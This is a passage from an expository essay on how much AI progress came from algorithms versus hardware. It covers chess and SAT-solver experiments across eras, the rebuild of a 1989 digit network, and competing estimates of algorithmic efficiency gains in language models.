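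In other experiments, reinforcement learning did more than this. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, applied it to a model with a billion weights at various points in its ordinary training. The model's results improved both when it had one attempt and when it had 32. The pattern that Yue and colleagues describe appeared only when the model had first learned to imitate worked solutions, which suggests that imitation had narrowed the range of solutions it tried. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess, where they could check every move. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes brought out correct moves that the model had been less than 5% likely to choose, but it also strengthened wrong moves.

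Even where reinforcement learning adds something, the result depends on the model it starts from. Shen and colleagues trained chess models with between 5 million and a billion weights. The better a model predicted human moves before reinforcement learning, the better it played afterward, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99. They saw the same pattern in a mathematics model with a billion weights. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) found that reinforcement learning did nothing for some small models that could carry out every step of a solution reliably but never put the steps together. It helped substantially once the models had been given a modest number of examples of complete solutions.

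How much a language model gains from reinforcement learning depends on its earlier training as well as its size. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) covers models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights, and the larger ones learned more efficiently, with diminishing gains. But *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) compares Qwen and Llama models with 3 billion weights each, and Qwen improved far more. Qwen already tended to check its work and go back after mistakes. When researchers trained Llama on text full of such behaviour before reinforcement learning, it improved about as much as Qwen. Bansal and colleagues found that adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical and reasoning text increased the gains from reinforcement learning more than making the model four times as large.

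Part of what looks like learning to reason in Qwen models may be recall. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments in which random rewards raised a Qwen mathematics model's test score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and another model, OLMo 2, improved little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but Qwen may have seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. The chess experiments avoid this problem because Shen and colleagues kept the test positions out of the training data.

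The old algorithm therefore needed a trained model as well as chips. That model depended on the transformer, large collections of text and, in DeepSeek's case, mixture-of-experts. A researcher in 1992 with today's GPUs and Williams's paper would still have needed most of the other advances in this section.

How strong the model has to be is less certain. The model that Bansal and colleagues trained began to benefit from reinforcement learning after only 4 billion tokens of earlier training, when its score on primary-school mathematics rose from about 2% to 18%, though some repeats failed. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, that earlier training took about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, almost exactly as much as Vaswani and colleagues used for their larger transformer in 2017. A laboratory might have seen a weak version of the effect seven years before o1 if it had chosen the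 right text and had enough compute for the reinforcement learning as well. But direct reinforcement learning worked less well on harder problems, so the result might not have persuaded anyone to continue.

### The cases compared

| Method | First published | First worked at scale | What changed in between | Explanation that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1997; forget gate added in 2000 | Mid-2010s | GPUs, more text and better training techniques | Shelved algorithm |
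| Attention | 2014 | By 2016, with LSTMs | Larger translation systems | New method with no long wait |
| Transformer | 2017 | 2017 | Nothing, though faster GPUs had made it practical to test many variants beforehand | Compute-enabled experimentation |
| Mixture-of-experts | 1991 | 2017 | Most experts stay idle; balanced loads; examples pooled across GPUs | Old idea that later experiments made workable |
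| Scaling laws | 2017 for data; 2020 for compute | 2020; corrected in 2022 | Hundreds of larger training runs | Compute-enabled experimentation |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | 1992 for policy gradients | 2024 | Strong trained models, automatic checking and far more compute | Shelved algorithm that also needed a trained model |

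## What happens when old methods meet new hardware, and new methods old hardware?

Case histories can't show how well a method would have done on another era's machines, but a few people have tested this directly by running an old program on a modern computer or restricting a modern program to an old computer's limits. Most chose digit recognition, chess or logic problems, which are small enough for both kinds of machine.

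### Rebuilding the 1989 digit network

In 2022, Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's first 1989 network, which had 9,760 weights and learned from 7,291 small images of digits. The original took three days to make 23 passes through the images on a Sun workstation. Karpathy's laptop needed 90 seconds, making it about 3,000 times faster. His copy misread 4.1% of 2,007 new digits (82), compared with 5.0% (102) in 1989.

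These error rates aren't strictly comparable. The 1989 images appear to be lost, so Karpathy shrank digits from MNIST to the same size. LeCun's group had also left out some details, such as how they connected two of the layers, so Karpathy had to guess them. Still, the results were close. New hardware made the old method much faster but hardly more accurate. On an A100, a GPU built for data centres, training even took longer than on the laptop, because the network was tiny and learned from one image at a time.

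Karpathy then kept the network's size and the 7,291 images fixed, and added modern techniques one after another.

| Change, added to all those above it | Passes through the images | Digits misread, of 2,007 |
|---|---|---|
| None (1989 recipe) | 23 | 82 |
| Error measure designed for choosing between categories | 23 | 87 |
| AdamW, a modern optimiser, with some weight decay | 23 | 72 |
| Shifting the training images by up to a pixel | 60 | 43 |
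| Dropout and rectified linear units | 80 | 32 |

The number of mistakes fell by about 60%. Training took almost four times as long, which would have meant nearly 12 days on the Sun workstation, but the finished network read digits just as quickly. So the hardware of 1989 could have run these techniques. Most of the last improvement came from dropout, since rectified units made little difference when Karpathy tried them alone in the original network.

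Other modern ideas did not help a network this small. Karpathy shrank a vision transformer, which applies the transformer to images, to about the same size, but could not get it to match the convolutional network. Anyone who invented the transformer in 1989 and tried it on digits would have had good reason to drop it. Karpathy also points out that residual connections and some other inventions only become relevant in much larger networks.

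More data helped too. With 50,000 images and 100 passes, the 1989 recipe made 54 mistakes, and adding the modern techniques reduced that to 24. Karpathy notes that the extra data would not have slowed the finished network. But training would have taken about three months on the Sun, because 100 passes through 50,000 images is about 30 times as much training as the original. Karpathy expected significant further gains to need a larger network, and thought a time traveller in 1989 would eventually have been stuck without a bigger computer.

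Karpathy concluded that progress in deep learning had for decades been "upper bounded by the computing infrastructure and the software ecosystem". In his view, AlexNet's three creators did the "final assembly", and most of the credit belongs to the thousands of engineers who built faster chips, bigger disks, GPU programming tools and the websites that made ImageNet possible.

The experiment supports the idea of an upper limit, but it also shows that researchers in 1989 were well below it, since they could have removed more than half of their network's mistakes with the computer they had. By 2025, Karpathy was giving the other inputs more credit. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that algorithms, data, hardware and software all had to improve together and that their contributions were "surprisingly equal". Digit recognition is a poor test of that, because a network that makes only 24 mistakes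 has little room to improve.

### Measuring progress in chess

Chess has a longer record than almost any other AI task, and the measure of success has stayed the same. Elo ratings predict results. A player rated d points above an opponent should average 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. A lead of 100 points means a score of 64%, and a lead of 400 means 91%.

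A chess program's rating depends on its computer and on how much time it has to compute. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* explains that the Swedish Chess Computer Association therefore plays programs against one another on standard hardware. Separating the program's effect on the rating from the computer's requires changing one while keeping the other fixed.

*How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (Christiano, 2021) proposes two matches between an old chess program and a new one, with a prize of up to $10,000 for a convincing version. In one, the old program runs on hardware from its own era, and the experimenter measures how little compute the new program needs to beat it. In the other, the new program runs on modern hardware, and the experimenter measures how much compute the old program needs to match it. If the new program is simply better, the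 ratio of the old program's compute to the new program's should be similar in both matches. If programmers have also adapted the new program to larger machines, the ratio should be higher in the match on modern hardware.

Hippke, a contributor to the same forum, had already done much of the work for the match on old hardware. *Measuring hardware overhang* (hippke, 2020) limited the number of positions that Stockfish 8, a strong program from 2016, could examine, and used published speed tests to work out which old computer each limit corresponded to. Stockfish 8 reached Garry Kasparov's rating of 2,850 at 68 million instructions per second, and an ordinary desktop processor from 1994 could run 70 million. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, used 480 special-purpose chess chips.

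Hippke estimated the overhang at roughly ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute. The overhang was smaller on the slowest machines, where no program could do much. Hippke slowed the program down without reducing its memory, so a real computer from 1994 would probably have done somewhat worse.

### Fritz and Stockfish

The best-known figures from these experiments come from a discussion under Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an essay on forecasting AI. Hippke had measured Stockfish's performance, and Paul Christiano used the resulting graphs to compare Stockfish 8 with Fritz, which won the world computer chess championship in 1995. Christiano estimated that modern algorithms would have cut the compute needed to win that championship by a factor of about 50, while modern hardware would have cut spending on compute by a factor of far more than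 1,000. A factor of 50 is between five and six doublings and a factor of 1,000 is about ten, so hardware contributed at least about twice as much as algorithms, measured in doublings.

Christiano then asked how to reach the level of 2015 instead. This time better algorithms mattered far more than extra compute, because old programs basically couldn't reach that level with any realistic amount of it.

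*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (hippke, 2021) matches Rebel 6, a strong chess program from the mid-1990s, against Stockfish 13 on the same modern hardware. The Fritz of 1995 was not tested because versions from before 2001 lack the standard connection for automated matches. Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games and lost the rest, which put it about 941 rating points behind. To make the two equal, Hippke had to give Rebel 21 seconds a move and Stockfish 0.026 seconds, a ratio of about 800.

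The factor of 800 is much larger than the factor of 50 for Fritz, as you would expect if part of the progress was adaptation to larger machines. But the programs differ in both comparisons, and Stockfish 13 uses a small neural network to judge positions while Stockfish 8 does not. The difference between the two factors therefore doesn't measure adaptation alone.

### Why the target level changes the answer

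More compute lets a chess program look further ahead, but each doubling adds less to its playing strength than the one before. In Hippke's data, Houdini 3, a program from 2013, gained 303 rating points when it went from searching 2,000 positions a move to 4,000, but only 79 when it went from 2 million to 4 million.

Older programs reach diminishing returns from compute sooner. By Hippke's estimate, Rebel gained 274 points from about 200 times as much compute as it had on a 1994 computer, or about 36 points per doubling. Stockfish 13 gained nearly 100 points per doubling as it went from the speed at which it matched Rebel to full speed. If Rebel kept gaining 36 points per doubling, it would need 26 more doublings, or about 70 million times the compute, to make up 941 points. In practice it would need more, because its gains would keep shrinking.

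People can reach the 1995 level of performance with either a better program or a faster computer, and can compare the cost of each, but a faster computer is no longer a real alternative to a better program when the target is a modern level. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* similarly finds that the measured progress of language-model algorithms depends on the amount of compute and the method chosen for comparison.

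The length of the period matters for the same reason. Hippke attributes about half of the rating gain over ten years to hardware, but only 22% over 25 years. The ten-year figure compares Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from eight years later. Hardware became about eight times as fast in that time, and running Stockfish 3 at the higher speed closed 189 of the 379 points between the two versions. These percentages measure how much the old program gained from faster hardware. The new program gained more from the same hardware, so measuring its gain instead would give hardware a larger share.

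People in the discussion disagreed about how to divide the credit between hardware and algorithms. Mark Xu suggested that each algorithm keeps improving over some range of compute, and that new algorithms are better mainly because their range is larger. Xu would count most of the extra performance as hardware progress, since the algorithm only made it possible to use the hardware. Vanessa Kosoy asked whether any amount of compute would let the old search methods for board games match AlphaGo, or a 1960s-style chatbot match GPT-3. If not, neither the hardware nor the algorithm would have been enough alone, and how to divide the credit is partly a matter of convention.

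### Logic problems on a real 1999 computer

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) reports the best-controlled experiment. It ran three old and three new SAT solvers on the same 200 problems, using both a Pentium III computer from 1999 and a Xeon computer from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes per problem and at most 512 megabytes of memory.

| Solver | Solved on the 1999 computer | Solved on the 2019 computer |
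|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

The new solvers on the old computer solved 94 problems on average, and the old solvers on the new computer solved 80. Each group solved 124 in total, counting every problem that at least one of its solvers could solve. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware.

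The old solvers solved an average of 53 problems on the old computer, and the new solvers averaged 191 on the new one, a gain of 138. Faster hardware alone added 27 problems, and better solvers alone added 41. The remaining 70, about half of the gain, appeared only when new solvers ran on new hardware, so they can't be attributed to either one alone.

The choice of problems also affected the result. Fichte and colleagues wanted problems that old solvers and old hardware had some chance of handling, so they avoided recent competition problems that were too large to run on the old computer. Every combination would have done well on a set of only easy problems, and the old computer would have failed on a set of only the largest ones, whatever solver it ran.

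### Were the new methods tuned for new machines?

In the chess discussion, Carl Shulman objected that new algorithms don't work well on old hardware. He took this as evidence that much software work consists of adapting programs to larger machines. If so, part of what looks like independent progress in algorithms comes from better hardware.

MapleSat19, which won a major solver competition in 2019, fits this description. It solved the most problems on the new computer, but on the old one it solved 29 fewer than Glucose, so anyone comparing the three solvers in 1999 would have ranked it last. Fichte and colleagues had no firm explanation, but suspected that its data structures and strong tuning for modern hardware contributed.

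Charlie Steiner replied to Shulman that modern versions of Stockfish beat historical programs even with the same resources, unless the computer is too old to have the memory to load Stockfish. Steiner agreed that programmers adapt software to the hardware they have. But Stockfish kept its factor-of-50 advantage in the Fritz comparison on a small computing budget, even though its developers had designed it for a large one.

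A modern team that worked on old machines might do better still. Christiano makes this point when proposing the two matches, saying that they would understate software progress if people had stopped trying to play well with little compute. Fichte and colleagues did not invite developers to enter a repeat of their challenge, because developers would probably optimise new solvers for old hardware and distort the comparison. That worry is reasonable if the aim is to compare existing solvers, but to find out what a 1999 computer could have done with today's knowledge, you would want developers to optimise for it.

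### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Hackaday's *Training A Transformer With 1970s-era Technology* (2026) describes how a developer named Damien trained a transformer on a PDP-11, a minicomputer of the 1970s. According to daily.dev's *Paper Tape Is All You Need*, the program fits in 32 kilobytes of memory and learns to reverse sequences of digits in five and a half minutes. Damien had to replace ordinary decimal arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic and look up some functions in tables. He also had to set the size of the weight adjustments in each layer by hand, because the usual optimiser takes too much memory.

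So a computer from the 1970s could have trained a model to use attention. But reversing digits is a toy task that an ordinary program does in a few lines. A researcher who saw this result in 1976 would have learned nothing about whether the same design could translate a sentence.

In *Introducing the Distributed Training Interactive Simulator*, Epoch AI simulated the largest training run that 2012 hardware could have supported. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took an estimated 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The Decoder's *GPT-4 could have been trained on 2012 GPUs* reports that the graphics cards used for AlexNet could have trained it at about ten times the cost of modern hardware. At the speed AlexNet's two cards achieved, even 10²⁵ FLOP would have taken two million such cards about three months. The simulation also takes the model's design for granted, although the transformer was not introduced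 until 2017.

Many recent comparisons change the hardware and the method together. Karpathy reported in January 2026, in a note quoted on programmer Simon Willison's weblog (2026), that training a model as good as GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and now costs about $73. The number of chip-hours fell from 5,376 to about 24, a factor of around 220, and the rest of the saving came from a lower hourly price. The 2026 chips are faster and the training recipe is better, so we can't tell from these figures how much each contributed.

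### Running a method is easier than finding it

An old machine may run a modern method well even if nobody could have used it to find that method. The five versions of the digit network in the table above needed 209 passes through the images in total, which would take about 27 days on the Sun. But Karpathy had 33 years of other people's results to help him choose what to try. At three days a run, LeCun's group could have tested about 120 versions of the original network in a year on one workstation. Karpathy's laptop could test that many in three hours.

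The finished program may also contain the results of computation that no old machine could have done. A commenter on Christiano's proposal gives the example of KataGo, a Go program that uses a neural network. Running on a single processor core and barely looking ahead, it plays better than older programs can on large computing clusters. But its network was trained on a huge number of games that the program played against itself, which required modern hardware. Moving KataGo to a computer from the 1990s would also move the results of that training.

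Christiano compared Fritz with Stockfish 8 partly to reduce this problem, since later versions rely on a trained network. The proposal also recommends leaving out libraries of opening moves and solved endgames if they would have taken too much compute to produce in the old program's day. But the problem is hard to remove entirely because, as Shulman points out, programmers have also used growing compute to refine the formulas with which chess programs judge positions. Some of the 50-fold advantage credited to Stockfish's algorithms may therefore have come from hardware that its developers used before the match.

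Tests of old methods have a different weakness, because a program written for one machine may not use another properly. When Fichte and colleagues compiled old solvers for modern 64-bit systems, the programs often crashed or solved fewer problems, so the researchers used 32-bit versions. Most chess programs from before about 1996 couldn't make good use of several processor cores. The original programmers might have fixed such faults within weeks of getting a new machine, but a test that leaves the program unchanged would count them as failures of the old idea.

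It is also uncertain how far results from chess apply to the rest of AI. Another commenter on the proposal argued that chess programs improved through many small tricks, while in some other fields a single paper has cut the compute needed by 20 orders of magnitude. Christiano replied that machine learning also advances through small tricks, and asked for examples of such leaps on problems that people already cared about. The digit experiment seems to fit Christiano's description better, since no single change removed most of the mistakes. But the experiment kept the network at its 1989 size, so it left out methods, such as the transformer, that are useful only in larger networks.

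## How fast do algorithms improve, and how much of the gain depends on scale?

The chess and logic experiments mostly compare programs from two dates. To estimate a yearly rate across many methods, researchers need a common unit. Most use the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which an old method's compute would have to rise to match a new method's performance.

Suppose that the part of a model's error above the floor, the level that no method can get below, is a × C^−α for the old method and b × C^−β for the new one. If the new method has a budget of C, setting the two errors equal gives

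gain = (a/b)^(1/α) × C^(β/α − 1)

If the exponents are equal, the second factor is 1 and the gain doesn't depend on C. If β is larger, the gain grows with the budget, as in the earlier example of methods A and B.

Researchers estimate gains either by training old and new methods until they perform equally well, or by fitting a statistical model to other people's published results.

### Early estimates

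Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, collected records from fields such as chess, Go, factoring and physics simulation. Grace generally estimated the gain from algorithms by subtracting hardware's estimated contribution from total progress. Chess programs, for example, had gained about 50 rating points a year for four decades, and hardware seemed to account for roughly half of that. In many fields, gains from algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware.

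Algorithms kept pace with hardware in very different fields, which would be surprising if new algorithms came from thought alone. Faster machines might have made known algorithms practical or helped people find new ones, and either would produce this pattern. But the data are noisy, and Grace warns that people tend to report on problems where progress has been fast, so the match could also partly reflect which fields had good records.

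*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) measures how much compute various image-recognition networks needed to match AlexNet's accuracy, mostly by retraining them. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed half as many operations for each pass through the training images and 22 times fewer passes, so it used 44 times less compute than AlexNet. The compute needed had therefore halved about every 16 months. Moore's law, the historical trend in chips, would have given an 11-fold gain over the same seven years.

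The figure depends on small choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and counting only those passes would reduce the gain to a factor of 30. Lowering the learning rate smoothly instead of in steps often made the newer networks look two to four times as efficient. Some of the improvements may also suit this set of photographs better than other tasks.

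Even with 44 times less compute needed for training, AlexNet's result would have been out of reach in 1989. The signal-processing chip that ran the digit network would have taken about 19 years to train AlexNet, instead of 820.

### The estimate of 22,000 times

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a version of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, which relates a model's error to its size and the amount of text it was trained on. Their version multiplies the effective size and the effective amount of text by constant factors each year. A 2020 model therefore counts as larger and trained on more text than a 2015 model with the same number of weights and training tokens.

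The fitted factors imply that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a gain of about 22,000 times. Ho and colleagues call this a naive extrapolation, and no model in their data directly shows a gain of even 10,000 times. The estimate also includes gains from better training text, because their method can't separate these from gains from better use of the same text.

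Even if the 22,000-fold figure is right, compute contributed more. The compute that developers used grew about a million-fold over the same period, which is about 20 doublings, while a 22,000-fold gain is between 14 and 15 doublings.

The formula also assumes that all laboratories have equally good algorithms in a given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that laboratories differ, and that each decides how much compute and data to use after seeing how good its methods are. If a laboratory with excellent methods collects less data because it can beat its rivals with a modest dataset, good results will often come from small datasets, and data will look less useful than it is. The formula will then count some of the improvement from larger datasets as algorithmic progress.

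If the laboratories with the best methods also have the most data, the estimate will be too low instead. Whitfill simulated both cases with a true growth rate of 45% a year, and the estimate was 93% in the first case and 16.5% in the second.

There is some evidence that Ho and colleagues' estimate is too high. Their data exponent, which measures how quickly error falls as data grows, is about 0.04, compared with about 0.37 in experiments that kept the algorithm fixed. They divide by this exponent to calculate the growth rate, so Whitfill's first guess is that the rate is about nine times too high. If that applied to the whole estimate, the total gain would be about 3-fold instead of 22,000-fold, because the correction divides the logarithm of the gain by nine. Whitfill cautions that the exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale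 of the models in their data.

### Adding up the inventions

Experiments avoid this bias because the researchers choose how much compute each method gets. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tests inventions separately to try to account for the 22,000-fold gain. The first tests were ablations, in which the researchers removed or replaced one part of a small transformer with 3.6 million weights and measured how much worse it got.

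Each change they tested gave less than a twofold gain. The largest, 1.87 times, came from moving the step that rescales the numbers passing through each layer. Using AdamW instead of a much older optimiser gave 1.67, and a newer way to mark word order gave 1.44 over the 2017 version. A newer activation function, the formula that each unit applies to its input, gave 1.17. Different schedules for lowering the learning rate differed by less than 5%.

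The gains were also smaller in combination. When the researchers put four older choices back at once, to approximate the transformer of 2017, the individual results implied a 3.55-fold loss of efficiency. They measured a loss of 1.33-fold from fitted curves, or 2.7-fold from individual training runs. From the LSTM to the modern transformer, they measured a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain they would have got by multiplying the individual gains. They compare this to putting a Ford Model T engine into a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T, so testing parts this way would overstate how much each new part contributes.

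Adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens raises the total to about 76-fold. The 22,000-fold estimate is still about 290 times larger.

### How the gain grows with compute

The ablations were all at one small scale, so the researchers next trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes. The transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million weights, and the LSTMs had up to 20.5 million. With each tenfold increase in compute, the error above the floor fell by about 19% for the modern transformer, 18.5% for the transformer with its 2017 parts, and 14% for the LSTM. So the later changes to the transformer seem to have helped by about the same factor at every scale, but the move from LSTMs to transformers helped more as compute grew.

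The transformer's gain over the LSTM was 7.9 times at the error level they used for the ablations, and 29 times at a lower error, which takes more compute to reach. At the compute levels of 2017, the curves imply a gain of about 77 times. Earlier estimates of the transformer's gain are somewhat lower. Ho and colleagues cite a gain of 61 times over a translation network from 2014, and Sanderson and colleagues estimate 20 to 50 times for runs of around 10¹⁹ FLOP.

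The second scale-dependent change was Hoffmann and colleagues' correction to the balance between model size and training text. The researchers calculated on paper how much compute a developer would waste by following Kaplan's advice, assuming Hoffmann's formula is correct. The two recipes are about equally good at 10¹⁹ FLOP. Hoffmann's is 3.7 times as compute-efficient at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and about 18 times as efficient at 10²⁴ FLOP. But many developers never said how they chose the size of their models, so nobody knows how many were following Kaplan's advice.

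For the compute levels of 2023, which the paper takes as 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the estimated total is 3,360 times.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with Kaplan's balance of size and text | 352 | 72% |
| Hoffmann's correction to that balance | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 12% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply. The total is 11.7 doublings, and the two scale-dependent changes supply 10.4 of them, or 88%.

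Ho and colleagues reached a very different result. They estimated that the transformer gave a 7.2-fold gain, or about 20% of the total on a logarithmic scale. In their formula, most other improvement comes from the passage of time. Developers' compute was growing quickly over the same years, so if a method became more useful with compute, its rising gains would have looked like the effect of steady new inventions.

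### How far the curves reach

The researchers had eight GPUs for three days of final experiments. By the usual estimate, their largest transformer run used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and their largest LSTM run about half that. The total of 3,360 applies to runs roughly 100,000 times larger.

The LSTM curve requires even more extrapolation. To match a transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, an LSTM would need more than 10²⁵ FLOP, over 100 million times the compute used in the largest LSTM run in the experiment.

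The total is therefore very sensitive to small errors in the exponents. Changing the gap between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the measured error at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, gives totals from 485 to 35,860 times. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the total across this range, so that finding is more robust than the 3,360-fold total.

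Poor tuning could affect both results. The researchers tuned the learning rate for each design, but they found very little published work on scaling LSTMs, whereas people have spent years learning how to scale transformers. With as much study, LSTMs might improve faster with compute than they did in this experiment. The experiment left out later variants such as xLSTM because it was meant to represent what people had before the transformer.

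The remaining difference from Ho and colleagues' estimate is larger than the paper reports. The paper compares its total gain of 3,360 times with their 22,000 and finds a gap of 6.5 times, but its total covers 2012 to 2023, while theirs starts in 2014. At Ho and colleagues' rate, with the compute needed halving every eight months, the gain over the same eleven years would be about 93,000 times, nearly 28 times the paper's total. The yearly gain is 2.1 times in the paper's estimate and about 3 times in Ho and colleagues'.

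Some articles quote other totals from an earlier version of the paper, including more than 20,000 times at 10²³ FLOP.

### Progress compared with what?

If gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on which old method you choose for comparison. Suppose a company trains a new mixture-of-experts transformer every year, changing only the amount of compute, which grows several-fold each time. Its algorithms would show no improvement over the previous year's, but they would appear to improve every year when compared with an older method that gains less from added compute.

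Suppose a company trains a new mixture-of-experts transformer each year with a larger budget but invents no new algorithms. Compared with an LSTM, its algorithms improve by about 63% a year, because the LSTM falls further behind as the budget grows. They don't improve at all compared with an ordinary transformer, because mixture-of-experts is worth about a factor of two at any scale. Both figures are correct, and they differ because they use different baselines.

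The size of the gain also depends on which model's compute budget you hold fixed. An LSTM would need about 1,300 times more compute to match a well-balanced 2017-style transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. But if you instead train the LSTM with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the same curves imply that the transformer could match it with only a few hundred times less compute.

A laboratory with a small budget would have seen much slower progress over the decade. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the paper estimates the total gain from algorithms at perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give over ten years.

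### Better data or better models?

None of this shows how much of the progress came from training text. An experiment from September 2026 varied the text and the model recipe separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the experimenters chose a publicly documented recipe for building and training a model, and a public collection of text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's, and the texts from pages linked on Reddit to a large, heavily filtered collection from across the web. The experimenters trained a model with every combination of recipe and text, and scored each one on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions.

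With 10¹⁹ FLOP, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text gave a gain of 12.0 times, and replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 recipe gave a gain of 3.7 times. Changing both gave a gain of about 15 times over the six years, or 1.57 times a year. Here too, the combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains, which is about 44.

This result is compatible with the LSTM experiments because it excludes the two changes that mattered most there, the switch to the transformer and the correction of Kaplan's mistake about how to balance model size and text. The transformer was already two years old in 2019, and the experimenters looked for the best balance for every recipe, including the older ones.

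Data may also matter less at larger scales. A small model can store little, so it benefits from careful filtering, while a large one can use a much wider range of text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which a company training a huge model would have to repeat many times. Many improvements to recipes keep long runs on thousands of chips from failing, and a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP is too small to show that benefit. The results also depend on which recipes, texts and tests the experimenters chose. One collection from the middle of the period did worse than the 2019 text, perhaps because its scientific papers and legal opinions helped little with general questions.

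Anson Ho, who helped produce the figure of 22,000, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026. Ho's best guess was that the compute needed for a given capability falls by about ten times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. This estimate covers better algorithms, better data and improvements in the later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning. The published estimates Ho collected allowed for anything from 1.1 to 300 times a year.

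Ho finds such rates hard to reconcile with how little the models have changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. A tenfold gain each year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient, yet both are transformers with fairly similar parts. Ho thinks data and scale-dependence both help explain the mismatch. For instance, a small model trained on a larger model's answers can seem extremely efficient. DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, with 3% of its training compute. But that 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, and DistilBERT couldn't have been made without BERT.

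However, Ho isn't convinced that this accounts for all of the measured progress. Some estimates try to exclude models trained on other models' output and still find very fast progress. Capabilities also improved over the previous year even though training compute grew little, and better data can explain that more easily than scale-dependent algorithms can.

| Estimate | Period | Total gain | Gain per year |
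|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown: networks matching AlexNet | 2012–2019 | 44 | 1.7 |
| Ho and colleagues: language models, including better data | 2014–2023 | 22,000 | 3 |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*: model design and training methods, at 2023 compute | 2012–2023 | 3,360 | 2.1 |
| Public recipes and texts, at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 2019–2025 | About 15 | 1.57 |
| Anson Ho's best guess, all stages of training | Early 2026 | – | 10 |

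These figures measure different things, so averaging them would mean little. The disagreement matters for AI forecasts. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI systems that do AI research could keep speeding up their own progress without extra compute. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the answer, more than all other inputs combined.

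### Which explanation do growing gains support?

A method whose advantage grows with compute is somewhat like a shelved algorithm, because people already have it and it becomes more valuable as hardware improves. On the extrapolated curves, the modern transformer's gain over the LSTM rises from about 77 times at 2017 compute levels to about 1,700 times at 2023 levels. Both figures compare the same two designs, so the extra factor of 22 comes from more compute, not from a new idea.

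But the same curves add to the evidence that hardware was not holding back the transformer in the years before 2017. The gain was already 29-fold in runs of about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, roughly a twentieth of the compute used to train AlexNet in 2012. A laboratory with the modern design that year would have seen its advantage on machines it already owned.

A method's gains can grow with scale even if nobody knew the method beforehand. Hoffmann's correction yields a larger gain with every increase in compute, but researchers found it through hundreds of training runs.

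*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme hypothetical example of dependence on scale, in which a system's capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of its algorithms and T is its training compute. With A at 100 and T at 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms, and they wouldn't help until T exceeded 100. Doubling T to 20 raises capability to 400.

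The paper then offers another reading of the evidence, in which researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. A company that plans to train a model ten times larger has good reason to look for methods that suit the larger model and to drop those that only help small ones. If budgets had stayed flat, researchers would have had no reason to look for large-scale methods and no way to test them. They might have found better methods for small runs instead, as university groups do to some extent today.

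This would make the dependence on scale partly a result of where people looked. It also explains why we don't have designs for enormously powerful systems that lack only the chips to run them. If all progress came from old ideas waiting for hardware, we would expect at least a few such designs, though they would be hard to recognise without the chips.

Some evidence suggests that people can find large gains at small scale when they try. The same paper reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's prediction error by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, though it gives no source. That is a factor of about 2.5 a year. In image recognition, EfficientNet reached AlexNet's accuracy with a small fraction of AlexNet's compute, so this gain didn't require a larger training run.

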